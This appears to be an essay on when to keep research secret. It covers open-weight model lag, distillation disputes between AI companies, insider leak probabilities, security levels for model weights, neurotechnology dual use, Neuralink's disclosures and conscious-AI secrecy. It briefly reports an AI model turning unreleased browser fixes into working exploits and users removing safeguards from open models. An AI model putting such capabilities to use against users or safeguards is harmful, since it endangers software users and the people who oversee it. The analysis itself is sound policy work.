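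The Nth Country Experiment ended with a weapon design on paper, and nobody had to build anything. It therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the usual reading, described by Wellerstein (2012) in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, that weapon design had essentially no secrets left. A real country would also have needed plutonium. The report on the experiment, which caused a stir when the government declassified it in 2003, put the cost of a suitable reactor and processing plants at around $60 million, plus about $10 million a year and several hundred staff to run them. James Frank, who edited the report, said that most technical people would consider knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer than blueprints. He also doubted that any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

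Unlike the physicists of the Manhattan Project, they also knew that a bomb could work. Two decades of open research on explosives and reactors had appeared since 1945, most of it written for other purposes. Each of those papers may have been harmless by itself. The government still redacts the list of public sources that the later physicists used, presumably because it would save anyone repeating the work much of the searching.

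When a replication needs no scarce material, partial information can be enough to complete it quickly, as happened with GPT-2. OpenAI held back the largest version in February 2019 but published a paper describing the model and released a smaller version. Two master's students at Brown University released a reproduction that August, about six months later, and Connor Leahy had already built his own copy by then. OpenAI released the full model in November.

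Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed one of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, who thought OpenAI had delayed too long, since researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it. The comparison is weak because that month gives developers time to patch the flaw, and no similar fix was coming for fake text. But the students showed that OpenAI could not count on more than about six months before someone reproduced its model. A well-funded propaganda agency could presumably have done it faster.

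Defensive measures can also supply clues. A software fix shows a skilled reader where the flaw was, but working out an attack from it used to take time and expertise. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave an AI model security fixes for a web browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This weakens a standard argument for disclosing software flaws, which assumes that users will have the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. Makers of headsets and brain implants have the same problem if they publish a fix's code before the devices have installed it.

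### How far open-weight models trail

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The best of these have consistently been somewhat less capable than the best *closed* models, which run only on computers that the developer controls. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model and an open one of similar ability. It is the best available measure of how long an AI ability stays under its developers' control, though it doesn't distinguish whether an open developer rediscovered a method, read about it, hired someone who knew it or distilled a rival's model.

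Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When the researchers instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

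Even six months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the comparison leaves out some closed models because their makers don't release them. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

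For misuse, the lag in a dangerous skill matters more than the average lag across all skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks lacked active defenders, so neither result shows what the models could do against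 a well-guarded company.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that a study by Lyptus Research put the lag on offensive cyber tasks at about 5.7 months, and in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.2's successor. The lag is an average and varies between tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had reached much the same conclusion about GLM-5.2.

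These figures show no consistent trend to project. The gap has narrowed since 2025 in AISI's tests of hacking, but it has widened slightly in Epoch AI's general index, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

The lag is measured from the closed model's release to the point when anyone can download an equivalent. A company that keeps a model to itself for half a year before release may therefore have an extra six months before an open equivalent appears. However, a rival company or an intelligence agency may have an equivalent much earlier than the public does. AISI also points out that users of an open model can remove its safeguards.

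### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission. Distillers need only the model's answers, so securing the weights does not stop them. They do need a way to query the model, so competitors can start distilling a publicly sold model the day it goes on sale but have almost no way to distil one kept entirely inside the company.

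In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, involving 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the campaign dated back to July and involved more than 15,000 users, a core group of whom it linked to Moonshot.

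Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment in June from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes a Chinese industry researcher, Tian Feng, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". When three American security agencies issued a joint warning about Chinese distillation on 8 September, China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses the technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. China has also threatened "countermeasures" if America uses the allegations to hold back Chinese AI.

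The Chinese reply is right that distillation is common. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from one of Moonshot's models to generate early training data, although Moonshot had published that model's weights for anyone to use. But this doesn't rebut the charge of using fake accounts. The public cannot settle that charge, because the accusing companies hold the account records and have a commercial interest in restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Anonymous sources later alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. When IBTimes UK covered the allegation, none of the three companies had confirmed it, and the article noted that similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other.

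Outsiders cannot tell how much time distillation has saved anyone. Developers can make it slower and more expensive by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards cut the amount of data harvested by 90% to 99%, and that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. These figures are the company's own and cover only the campaigns it detects. Some distillers also reportedly buy records of legitimate customers' conversations, which banning fake accounts does not prevent.

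A copy made this way is usually partial, because the student model learns only from the teacher's answers and so learns little about abilities the teacher refuses to display. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest hacking tasks. If that is right, refusing dangerous requests protects an ability from copying as well as from direct misuse. It would not protect general skills such as programming, which the model has to display to paying customers.

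### Leaks by insiders

Others can get a result much sooner through a leak than through their own research, and it takes only one recipient to leak it. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy on a public forum.

Most people who hold a secret never leak it, but as with the unilateralist's curse, a small chance per person adds up, and here it also adds up over time. If *n* people each have a chance *q* of leaking in any one year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak within *t* years is

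1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*nt*</sup>.

Suppose, using invented values, that 200 people know about a project and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. Two years then contain 400 person-years of risk, and 0.995<sup>400</sup> is about 0.13, so the chance of a leak is about 87%. The chance passes 50% after a little more than eight months. With 20 people instead of 200, the two-year chance falls to 18%. To keep the two-year chance at 5% with all 200, each person's yearly chance would have to be about 0.013%, or one leak in nearly 8,000 person-years.

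In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes published a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, to work out whether large conspiracies could stay secret. He calculated the chance φ that at least one of the *N* people involved would expose the secret in a year, φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and took the chance of exposure by year *t* to be

1 − e<sup>−φ*t*</sup>.

With the invented values above, φ is 63% and this formula gives a 72% chance of a leak within two years, instead of 87%. The formula treats a yearly *probability* of 63% as a *rate* of 0.63 leaks per year, which produces only a 47% chance of a leak in the first year. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the formula also implies that even a secret shared by a million people would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

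The original model also applied the current number of conspirators to the whole period. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could therefore fall, which is impossible because a secret can't be hidden again once it is out. The journal, PLOS ONE, published a correction later in 2016. For a group whose size changes, the sound method is to add up the risk year by year.

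These mathematical faults matter less than the value of *p*. Grimes estimated it at about four in a million per person per year, based on three exposed secrets, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. At that rate, 200 people would have about a 0.16% chance of a leak in two years, compared with 87% at the invented rate.

Neither number is a good guide to a particular laboratory. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more frequent than they are. But he also counted about 30,000 people as party to the surveillance secret, and many of them presumably knew nothing about it, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. AI researchers change employers often and discuss work with friends at rival companies, so they may well leak at a higher rate than spy agency staff. People also don't leak independently, since a scandal or a round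 of dismissals can give many of them a motive at once.

The arithmetic is more reliable for comparing plans than for predicting leaks. When each person's chance of leaking is very small, cutting the number of people who know from 200 to 20 cuts the risk to about a tenth, whatever the exact rate. Halving the time reduces the risk as much as halving the number of people. This is the appeal of very small, closed teams, such as the sealed projects that some writers propose for brain emulation. It also gives a laboratory a reason to exclude outside checkers, though two or three carefully chosen checkers add little risk when 200 employees already know about the project.

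How soon others can reproduce the work also depends on what leaks. A departing researcher can remember an idea and take it elsewhere without any security system detecting it. Model weights are too large to memorise, so a leaker has to copy a file, which a security system might detect.

### Theft of model weights

Theft gives an attacker the finished model at full quality, without any research. The security around the file slows theft. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts that security into five levels by the strongest attackers each should usually stop.

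| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

When RAND published the report, it thought that companies could not reach SL5 on their own and that reaching it would take years of work and help from governments.

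The levels help identify who wants the model badly enough to beat its protection, but they don't translate into months. SL3 may protect a model that interests only fraudsters for as long as anyone cares about it. But if a major power has made stealing the model a priority, a company at SL3 should assume that it could already have been stolen, and that the company might not find out. The small number of public cases is weak evidence of safety, because successful thieves rarely reveal themselves and victims also have reasons to keep quiet.

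Poor security also undermines the justification for withholding a model. A laboratory that refuses to let scientists examine its weights because of the danger, but stores them at SL2, shuts out people who might find its mistakes without protecting the weights from the people it says it fears. A reviewer assessing a decision to keep a model secret should ask about the security level early.

### When delay helps

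A secret can be lost through rediscovery, a leak or theft, so an estimate of how long it will last has to combine the chances of all three. Suppose a laboratory thinks that within six months there is a 30% chance of rediscovery, a 10% chance of a leak and a 5% chance of theft. If these are independent, the chance that the secret lasts six months is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%. Better security against theft could raise that to 63% at most, because most of the risk comes from rediscovery.

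The value of those months depends on what people do with them. In the case of the dementia program, suppose a rival laboratory will release a working version in four months, but headset makers need six months from the day they hear of the problem to get the protective update onto people's devices. *Exposure* here means the time during which employers can get a working program and the headsets are still unprotected.

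| Choice | Employers can get it from | Update ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Tell the headset makers privately | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Tell nobody | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |

Telling nobody delays the six months of exposure but does not shorten it, because the headset makers start work only when the rival's version appears. If the defence takes *D* months and rediscovery takes *R*, telling defenders privately reduces the exposure from *D* months to *D* − *R*, or to zero if *R* is longer than *D*.

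The table assumes that the rediscovery is public, so silence can be worse than it shows. If an employer's contractor secretly rebuilt the program in month 4 and nobody noticed until month 7, the update would not be ready until month 13, and the exposure would last nine months. The more likely attackers are to keep their discovery secret, the stronger the case for warning defenders early.

Each person the team warns privately could leak the program. Suppose one of the headset makers leaks it after a month. Employers would then have it from month 1, three months earlier than if the team had said nothing, although the exposure would last five months instead of six. The team can reduce this risk by describing which signal the headsets need to remove, without handing over the program.

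People making this calculation tend to use their average guess for *R*, which can badly understate the exposure. Exposure never falls below zero, so a slow rediscovery cannot make up for a fast one. Suppose the defence takes six months and the team thinks that rediscovery is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 12 months. The average is also six months, which would imply that a private warning eliminates the exposure. But the exposure would be four months in the first case, two in the second and none in the third, which is an average of two. Teams should therefore worry most about the short estimate. For hacking abilities, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months would leave a six-month defence with anything from two months of exposure to none, and no team should plan on having seven months.

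Postponing the harm can be worthwhile even if it does not shorten the time people are exposed, for instance if a law protecting employees is due to take effect in the meantime. If no defence is possible, delay is the only benefit of secrecy, and four months may still matter to the people who would have been harmed. But a laboratory that tells nobody should be able to name something that will have changed by the end of the four months. If it cannot, it should warn whoever could start work on a defence.

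## Handling sensitive results in neurotechnology

How much a neurotechnology laboratory should keep secret depends first on what its devices can do, and they can do much less than the phrase "mind reading" suggests.

### What brain devices can do in 2026

A *brain–computer interface* (BCI) connects the nervous system to a machine, such as a computer or a robotic arm. Electrodes on the scalp need no surgery but pick up a blurrier signal than implanted ones.

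The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a conference on the subject in November 2025. Its summary, *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, lists what laboratories have achieved. Researchers can infer what a person has seen, turn brain signals into speech, and decode some "inner speech", or words a person imagines without saying them. UNIDIR describes some of the speech work as non-invasive, but the studies it cites used electrodes on or in the brains of people with severe paralysis. Scalp devices are still slow, noisy and inaccurate outside the laboratory, and brain-computer interfaces cannot decode complex thoughts. The headband imagined at the start, which types out its wearer's silent words, does not exist. Consumer headsets can estimate attention and track sleep, and a person can steer a small drone with a commercial wearable.

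Devices that alter brain activity are also limited. Deep brain stimulation requires surgery, and weak currents through the scalp have subtler effects. *The Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) describes an experiment in which such a current reduced volunteers' unconscious bias against outsiders, but adds that nobody knows exactly which parts of the brain these techniques affect.

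Armed forces are interested in neurotechnology, but their work is mostly confined to laboratories. UNIDIR expects them to use it first in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, where conditions are easier to control than in combat.

A paper on decoding the brain seldom gives an interrogator a method they could use immediately. The recordings behind it may be a greater hazard. AI is getting better at matching brain scans to the people they came from, which makes the scans harder to anonymise than researchers once thought.

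### Which findings raise concern

**Interrogation.** Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use as a sign of brain activity. Some studies have found patterns linked to lying, and two companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, claimed to offer lie detection based on them. But volunteers in these studies lie because a researcher has told them to, while someone accused of a real crime may be frightened whether guilty or not, and a guilty person may try to fool the test. UNIDIR also warns that people tend to assume brain data is accurate. An unreliable lie detector can therefore do as much harm as a good one if the interrogator believes its results. As with the dementia program, published error rates would give the person tested grounds to object.

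Research on memory is harder to judge because the same techniques could help a doctor treat trauma or a captor manipulate a prisoner. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for UNIDIR, report that scientists have developed several techniques for selectively strengthening or erasing memories.

**Enhancing or impairing soldiers.** Armies hope that stimulation will keep soldiers alert or speed up their training, and that BCIs will let them control drones without a joystick. More speculatively, commanders could use implants to influence a soldier's emotions and decisions. *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface* (2018) sorts military interfaces into restorative, augmentative and disruptive ones, and accepts a different level of risk to the subject for each. These categories are useful for approving a trial but less so for deciding what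 to publish, because one finding can belong in all three. A study that locates the circuit for staying awake may help treat a sleep disorder, keep a pilot alert on a long flight, or make an enemy pilot fall asleep.

Drugs that impair the nervous system are more developed than devices that do. In 2002 Russian forces used a fentanyl-type drug to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre, and many hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which left it unclear whether such drugs were allowed. In 2021 its members decided that spraying these drugs as an aerosol does not count as legitimate law enforcement.

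**Intrusion into implants.** An attacker who gets into a connected device could steal brain data, send false signals that cause unwanted movements, or shut the device down. *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* (2025), published by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, predicts that the risks will grow as devices get better at both reading from the brain and sending signals to it. Mantellassi and Madziwa avoid the term "brain hacking" because the attacker is breaking into a device, as in earlier forms of hacking.

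A researcher who finds a software flaw in a device can warn the maker before publishing, as with any other software, but only if the maker still exists. Second Sight, which made an implant to restore some vision, ran into financial trouble and left its users without support. UNIDIR warns that abandoned devices can become security vulnerabilities. If nobody can issue a fix, publishing a working attack helps only attackers, as with the building locks that owners could secure only by replacing them. The researcher should still warn clinics, regulators and people with the implant, who may want to switch off its wireless connection or have it removed.

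### Regulation instead of a ban

In 2018 the bioethicists Marcello Ienca, Fabrice Jotterand and Bernice Elger proposed a *neurosecurity framework* in the journal Neuron. The University of Basel's *From Healthcare to Warfare* (2018) summarises their case. They reject an outright ban on military neurotechnology because a ban could delay treatments for people with Alzheimer's disease or spinal injuries and push military experiments underground.

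The first reason is strong, because medical and military research in this field are hard to separate. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for much of the work on prosthetic limbs that patients control with their thoughts. The second reason is weaker. Armies can classify a legal programme too, so allowing the research doesn't guarantee that outsiders will hear about it.

Instead of a ban, Ienca and his colleagues propose three things:

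- regulation calibrated to the particular risks of neurotechnology, especially to mental privacy (control over information about one's own mind) and mental integrity (freedom from harmful interference with it);
- ethical guidelines, including a code of conduct for military research;
- training to make neuroscientists aware of how others might misuse their work.

Training is the cheapest of these and probably the easiest to introduce. A scientist who has never thought about interrogation is unlikely to notice that her paper on memory is relevant to it. But Issues in Science and Technology reports that Malcolm Dando, a leading campaigner for such education, doubts it can match the scale of the problem. A code of conduct is also limited, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a classified laboratory follows it.

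### Naming the harmful uses

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost around €1 billion. Its funding rules required an exclusive focus on civil applications. Its ethics group came to think that this rule did not address the real problem, because a project with peaceful intentions can still produce results that others use for hostile purposes. Civil and military research were also hard to separate in practice. The project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) recounts that civil and military bodies may fund the same research, and that armies may use it for civilian purposes.

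In December 2018 the group responded with Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues' *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use'*, in which it asked researchers to consider four areas of use.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Political | A government uses research on unconscious attitudes to manipulate voters or manage protests |
| Security | Police use a drug that acts on the brain to subdue a crowd |
| Intelligence | An agency scans a suspect's brain for signs of lying |
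| Military | A soldier controls distant robots through an implant |

Aicardi and colleagues count work in these areas as *research of concern* if people could use it to threaten the peace, health, safety, security or well-being of citizens, or if the researchers proceed "without responsible regard to such potential uses". Under the second condition, a team can be at fault for not considering these uses, even if it would have found no cause for concern.

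The four areas prompt more specific questions than "could this be misused?", but they don't indicate how bad a use would be. An anti-smoking campaign informed by brain research counts as political, as does an attempt to rig opinion before an election. The list covers governments, police forces, spy agencies and armies, but not private companies, such as an employer that buys the dementia program described earlier in order to get rid of staff. The Human Brain Project's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, a later online tool for researchers, adds "other purposes" to the four, which fixes the omission but makes the list somewhat less precise.

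Research Professional News reported that the ethics group also saw a conflict with the project's commitment to sharing, because open science makes it difficult to manage responsibly how others apply brain research. A laboratory that puts its data and software online for everyone cannot choose who uses them. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*, the group recommended stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses, and the project set up a working group to evaluate its own research. The Board also consulted 2,289 citizens in 12 countries about what the project should do if security or military bodies wanted to use its results. These measures make it more likely that someone raises a concern before publication, but the researchers must still decide which data or methods to hold back.

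### UNIDIR's proposals

UNIDIR approaches neurotechnology from the perspective of international security. Its 2025 conference summary suggests that governments treat brain data as a strategic asset, much as some already treat genetic data. Recordings might reveal how much stress a soldier can bear, how she makes decisions or how easily others could influence her. UNIDIR therefore suggests strict rules on storing, reusing and transferring such data, with particular scrutiny when a foreign company hosts military recordings.

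It also suggests encrypting neural signals, having teams attack devices to find their weaknesses, and introducing export controls, which might cover BCIs, high-resolution sensors and AI models trained on brain data. Mantellassi and Madziwa add that governments would need to specify exactly which technologies the controls cover and take care not to obstruct medical devices.

These measures would restrict access, but states could also be more open by voluntarily reporting research of potential military significance, to build confidence in one another. A government could do both by reporting that a programme exists and what it is for, while keeping its recordings and designs secret. However, because reporting would be voluntary, a state could leave out the programme that would worry its neighbours most.

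Strict rules on brain data could also harm science. UNIDIR notes that the datasets used to train devices underrepresent women, older people and people from the Global South, which can make the devices less accurate for them. Researchers will find this problem harder to detect and correct if recordings cannot cross borders. For ordinary medical data, letting approved scientists run their tests where the data are stored would be better than treating every recording as a state secret.

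Secrecy about an implant can hurt the person who has it. In one of UNIDIR's examples, an army captures an enemy soldier whose implant is classified. If it fails, the army's doctors may be unable to diagnose or treat the problem. His captors also may not know whether he can still use it to call in an attack, so they might keep treating him as a threat after he has surrendered. UNIDIR suggests building in an off switch for the user and having a third party verify that the device is off. The doctors need to know how to recognise and disable the implant, but an enemy would want the same information. The maker can reduce this conflict by designing an off switch that works only with the user's cooperation and by giving the emergency medical instructions to a neutral body in advance.

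### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation treats openness mainly as a duty to the person whose brain is being measured. It warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile staff, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. A company that followed this advice could keep its algorithm confidential, but it would have to tell workers that it was recording them and what it did with the recordings.

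UNESCO's separate 2021 Recommendation on Open Science says that access to scientific knowledge should be as open as possible and that any restrictions must be proportionate and justified. The grounds it accepts include national security, privacy, respect for research subjects and intellectual property. These cover nearly every reason for secrecy that a neurotechnology company might give, so the main limit on secrecy is the requirement that restrictions be proportionate.

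Unlike treaties, UNESCO recommendations do not bind states. UNIDIR observes that international efforts on neurotechnology, including UNESCO's, have raised awareness of misuse and coercion but have not yet dealt with military applications. *Cognitive frontiers* (2025) says that no binding international framework exists. Medical-device rules cover safety, effectiveness and consent, but regulators wrote them before consumer headsets became common.

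None of these proposals would settle whether to publish a particular result. Suppose a hospital team finds one pattern of scalp stimulation that keeps tired people awake and another that makes them drowsy. Ienca and his colleagues would want the team to be trained and to follow a code of conduct. Aicardi and colleagues would want it to consider what the police or an army might do with the second pattern. UNIDIR would want the recordings to be secure. The team would still have to decide whether to print the settings for the second pattern, and to do that it would have to ask the general questions about who gains from publication and how much.

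### What Neuralink disclosed, and when

Most arguments over secrecy in neurotechnology are about how well a product works, not about interrogation or war. The best-known case is Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. Its coin-sized implant records from 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the brain. A person with paralysis can use the implant to move a computer cursor by thought.

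Neuralink tested early devices on monkeys at the University of California, Davis. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which opposes animal experiments, sued to obtain the university's records. In February 2022 it alleged that at least 15 of 23 monkeys had died and that many had suffered badly. Neuralink denied mistreating animals and said in a blog post that vets had put down two animals on a planned date and six on medical advice. It attributed those six deaths to one surgical complication, one device failure and four suspected device-associated infections.

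In December 2022 Reuters reported that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, and that some employees blamed rushed work for unnecessary deaths. The US Department of Agriculture said in 2023 that it had found no breaches of animal-welfare rules, apart from a 2019 incident that the company had reported itself. In September 2023 Musk wrote that no monkey had died as a result of a Neuralink implant. That claim is hard to reconcile with the device failure and infections in the company's own account.

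Neuralink implanted its first device in a volunteer before listing the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register where researchers state in advance what they will do and how they will measure success. The company announced in May 2023 that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the trial. It started recruiting in September and published a brochure for volunteers. Surgeons implanted the device in January 2024, and Musk announced it the next day on his social network, X. American law does not require small feasibility studies of devices to register, but leading medical journals expect researchers to register before the first volunteer enrols, because a public plan makes it harder to change the definition of success later. The bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Jonathan Moreno criticised the company for doing science by press release. The trial appeared on the register in May 2024.

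In March 2024 Neuralink introduced its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in a live broadcast in which he played chess by moving a cursor with his implant. On 8 May the company disclosed in a blog post that some of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, leaving fewer working electrodes and worse cursor control. The Wall Street Journal reported the problem the same day. Neuralink said it had changed its software to make better use of the remaining signals, and that Arbaugh's control was now better than at the start. The company did not say in the post how many threads had retracted. Later that month the Journal reported that about 85% had.

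Reuters then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Neuralink had known for years from animal tests that the threads might retract, but had judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. According to the same report, the FDA knew of the risk from the company's application. In August 2024 Neuralink said that for its second patient it had reduced brain movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain, and had seen no retraction.

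Arbaugh remained enthusiastic about the device, and his improved control of the cursor was a real achievement. But a single performance score is an inadequate report, because better software can hide a failing connection for a while. Viewers of the March broadcast saw him playing chess and could not tell that he was losing electrodes. A surgeon or prospective volunteer needs to know about both the performance and the failing connection.

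In January 2026 Neuralink said that its trials had 21 participants and had recorded no serious adverse events related to the device. These are the company's own figures. In medical trials, "serious" refers to events such as death, a hospital stay or lasting disability, so a thread that retracts and reduces a patient's control may not count. The number of working electrodes in each participant over time would be more informative. The first study is due to take about six years, so its final report will not be available until around 2030.

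### Who could use the details

The disputed facts about Neuralink differ greatly from the ones an attacker would want.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Who else would want it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan and measures of success | None | Volunteers, independent scientists |
| How many threads retracted, and when | None | Volunteers, surgeons, regulators, competitors |
| Causes of animal deaths | None | Volunteers, ethics committees, regulators, competitors |
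| Thread materials and robot settings | Very little | Competitors, surgeons who may have to remove an implant |
| Decoding software | Some, if the attacker can also intercept the signals | Competitors, scientists checking the company's scores |
| A patient's raw recordings | Considerable, since they may reveal private information | The patient, scientists checking the results |
| Security keys and unfixed flaws | Great | The company, security testers |

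Knowing that an implant's threads came loose does not help anyone break into it. Concern about misuse therefore cannot justify delaying disclosure of anything in the first three rows, and the company has not used that argument. It would have a good case for keeping the information in the last two rows secret, but its critics were not asking for that information.

Privacy is a better reason for delay. When a trial has one participant, every result is a fact about him, and the company should not publish his medical details without his consent. But that reason weakened once Arbaugh appeared in public, and it never applied to the trial's plan or the animals.

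If Reuters was right that the FDA knew about the risk of retraction, Neuralink did not conceal it from the body that approved the trial. Confidential reporting of this kind lets officials stop a dangerous study without the company having to reveal its design to rivals. It is less useful to a volunteer choosing between trials, or to an outside surgeon who might spot a problem that both the company and the regulator had missed.

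Neuralink has a commercial reason to say little about why its threads retracted, because a rival could use the explanation to avoid the same fault without paying for the research. But the rival's patients would also avoid a second operation. A fair compromise would be for the company to publish the failure promptly, including the number of threads lost and the effect on the patient, and to keep the engineering details of its remedy secret for longer.

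## Withholding details of brain emulations and conscious AI

Some researchers want to build software that works like a brain. This work raises two arguments for secrecy that do not apply to brain implants such as Neuralink's. The first is that if a laboratory built a conscious AI, other people could copy it and make the copies suffer. The second is that research on reproducing a human brain in a computer may give AI developers new methods that are dangerous to people, long before anyone reproduces a whole brain.

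### Protecting a conscious AI from copyists

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for AI laboratories to adopt voluntarily and publicly. Under these principles, laboratories should study AI consciousness mainly to prevent mistreatment. They should build conscious systems only if doing so serves that purpose and they can limit the suffering, and they should proceed gradually, with outside advice. They should also avoid overconfident claims about consciousness.

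Under the fourth principle, laboratories should share what they learn, except where this would help irresponsible people create conscious systems that might be mistreated or cause harm. A team that believed it had built a conscious system should not generally publish the full technical details. If the information is sensitive enough, only "vetted experts and authorities" should receive it.

This advice depends on five premises.

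1. *An AI system could be conscious.* In 2023 Butlin and other researchers used neuroscientific theories to list fourteen "indicators", features that make a system more likely to be conscious. No system they examined had more than a few, but engineers could apparently build most of them with existing methods. The list assumes *computational functionalism*, the view that a system is conscious if it runs the right computations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this view and thinks that only living things can be conscious.
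2. *It could suffer, and its suffering would matter.* Most philosophers accept that suffering matters morally, whoever or whatever experiences it. Whether a conscious AI would have experiences that feel bad is less clear.
3. *Other people would copy and mistreat it.* Software is cheap to copy, so there could be a great many victims. The copyists could be careless rather than cruel, and if the system were commercially useful they would have a reason to run it constantly.
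4. *They could not easily build one without the details.*
5. *The laboratory can keep the details safe.*

Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think any existing system was conscious. But they thought the possibility of conscious AI was serious enough to plan for, and cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 estimated at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade. They gave less attention to the last two premises, both of which are open to doubt.

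### Metzinger's moratorium

In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on this kind of research, a stronger measure than secrecy. According to Butlin and Lappas, he reasons that successful research would help, and might encourage, people who would create suffering AI through malice or neglect.

They reply that the same research can prevent suffering. If scientists found a feature that consciousness requires, companies could leave it out of their products. Better tests could help developers detect consciousness during training, and regulators need to know what they are regulating. A moratorium might not prevent conscious AI, because a company could build it by accident. The designers of the Perceiver, an AI architecture from 2021, unintentionally reproduced parts of a *global workspace*, a shared channel that makes information available to many parts of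 a mind at once. According to one leading theory, a global workspace is what makes a mind conscious.

The reply is convincing for research on how to test for consciousness and what it requires. Such findings also suit partial publication, because a company that wants to avoid building a conscious AI needs to know only one required feature to leave out, whereas someone trying to build one needs to know them all. The reply is less convincing for experiments that build conscious systems. Butlin and Lappas accept that some of this work would produce hazardous information and say it "could be adequately protected", but they do not show how.

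The possibility of creating conscious AI by accident also weakens their case for secrecy. If ordinary commercial development can produce a conscious AI, a rival could build one without the withheld details, so hiding them would protect few systems. The rival would instead need a warning that such systems might be conscious. Withholding the details does more good if consciousness requires an unusual design that nobody would build by chance.

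### Who would do the vetting

Butlin and Lappas don't say who should choose the vetted experts. If the laboratory does, it can pick people who share its theory of consciousness, and that could settle the verdict in advance. The neuroscientist Mark Solms thinks that an artificial system would be conscious if it maintained itself, predicted its surroundings and balanced several competing needs. Seth also thinks that brains work by prediction, but he links this to the metabolism of living cells. Solms might therefore judge a system to be conscious, and Seth might disagree after studying the same blueprints.

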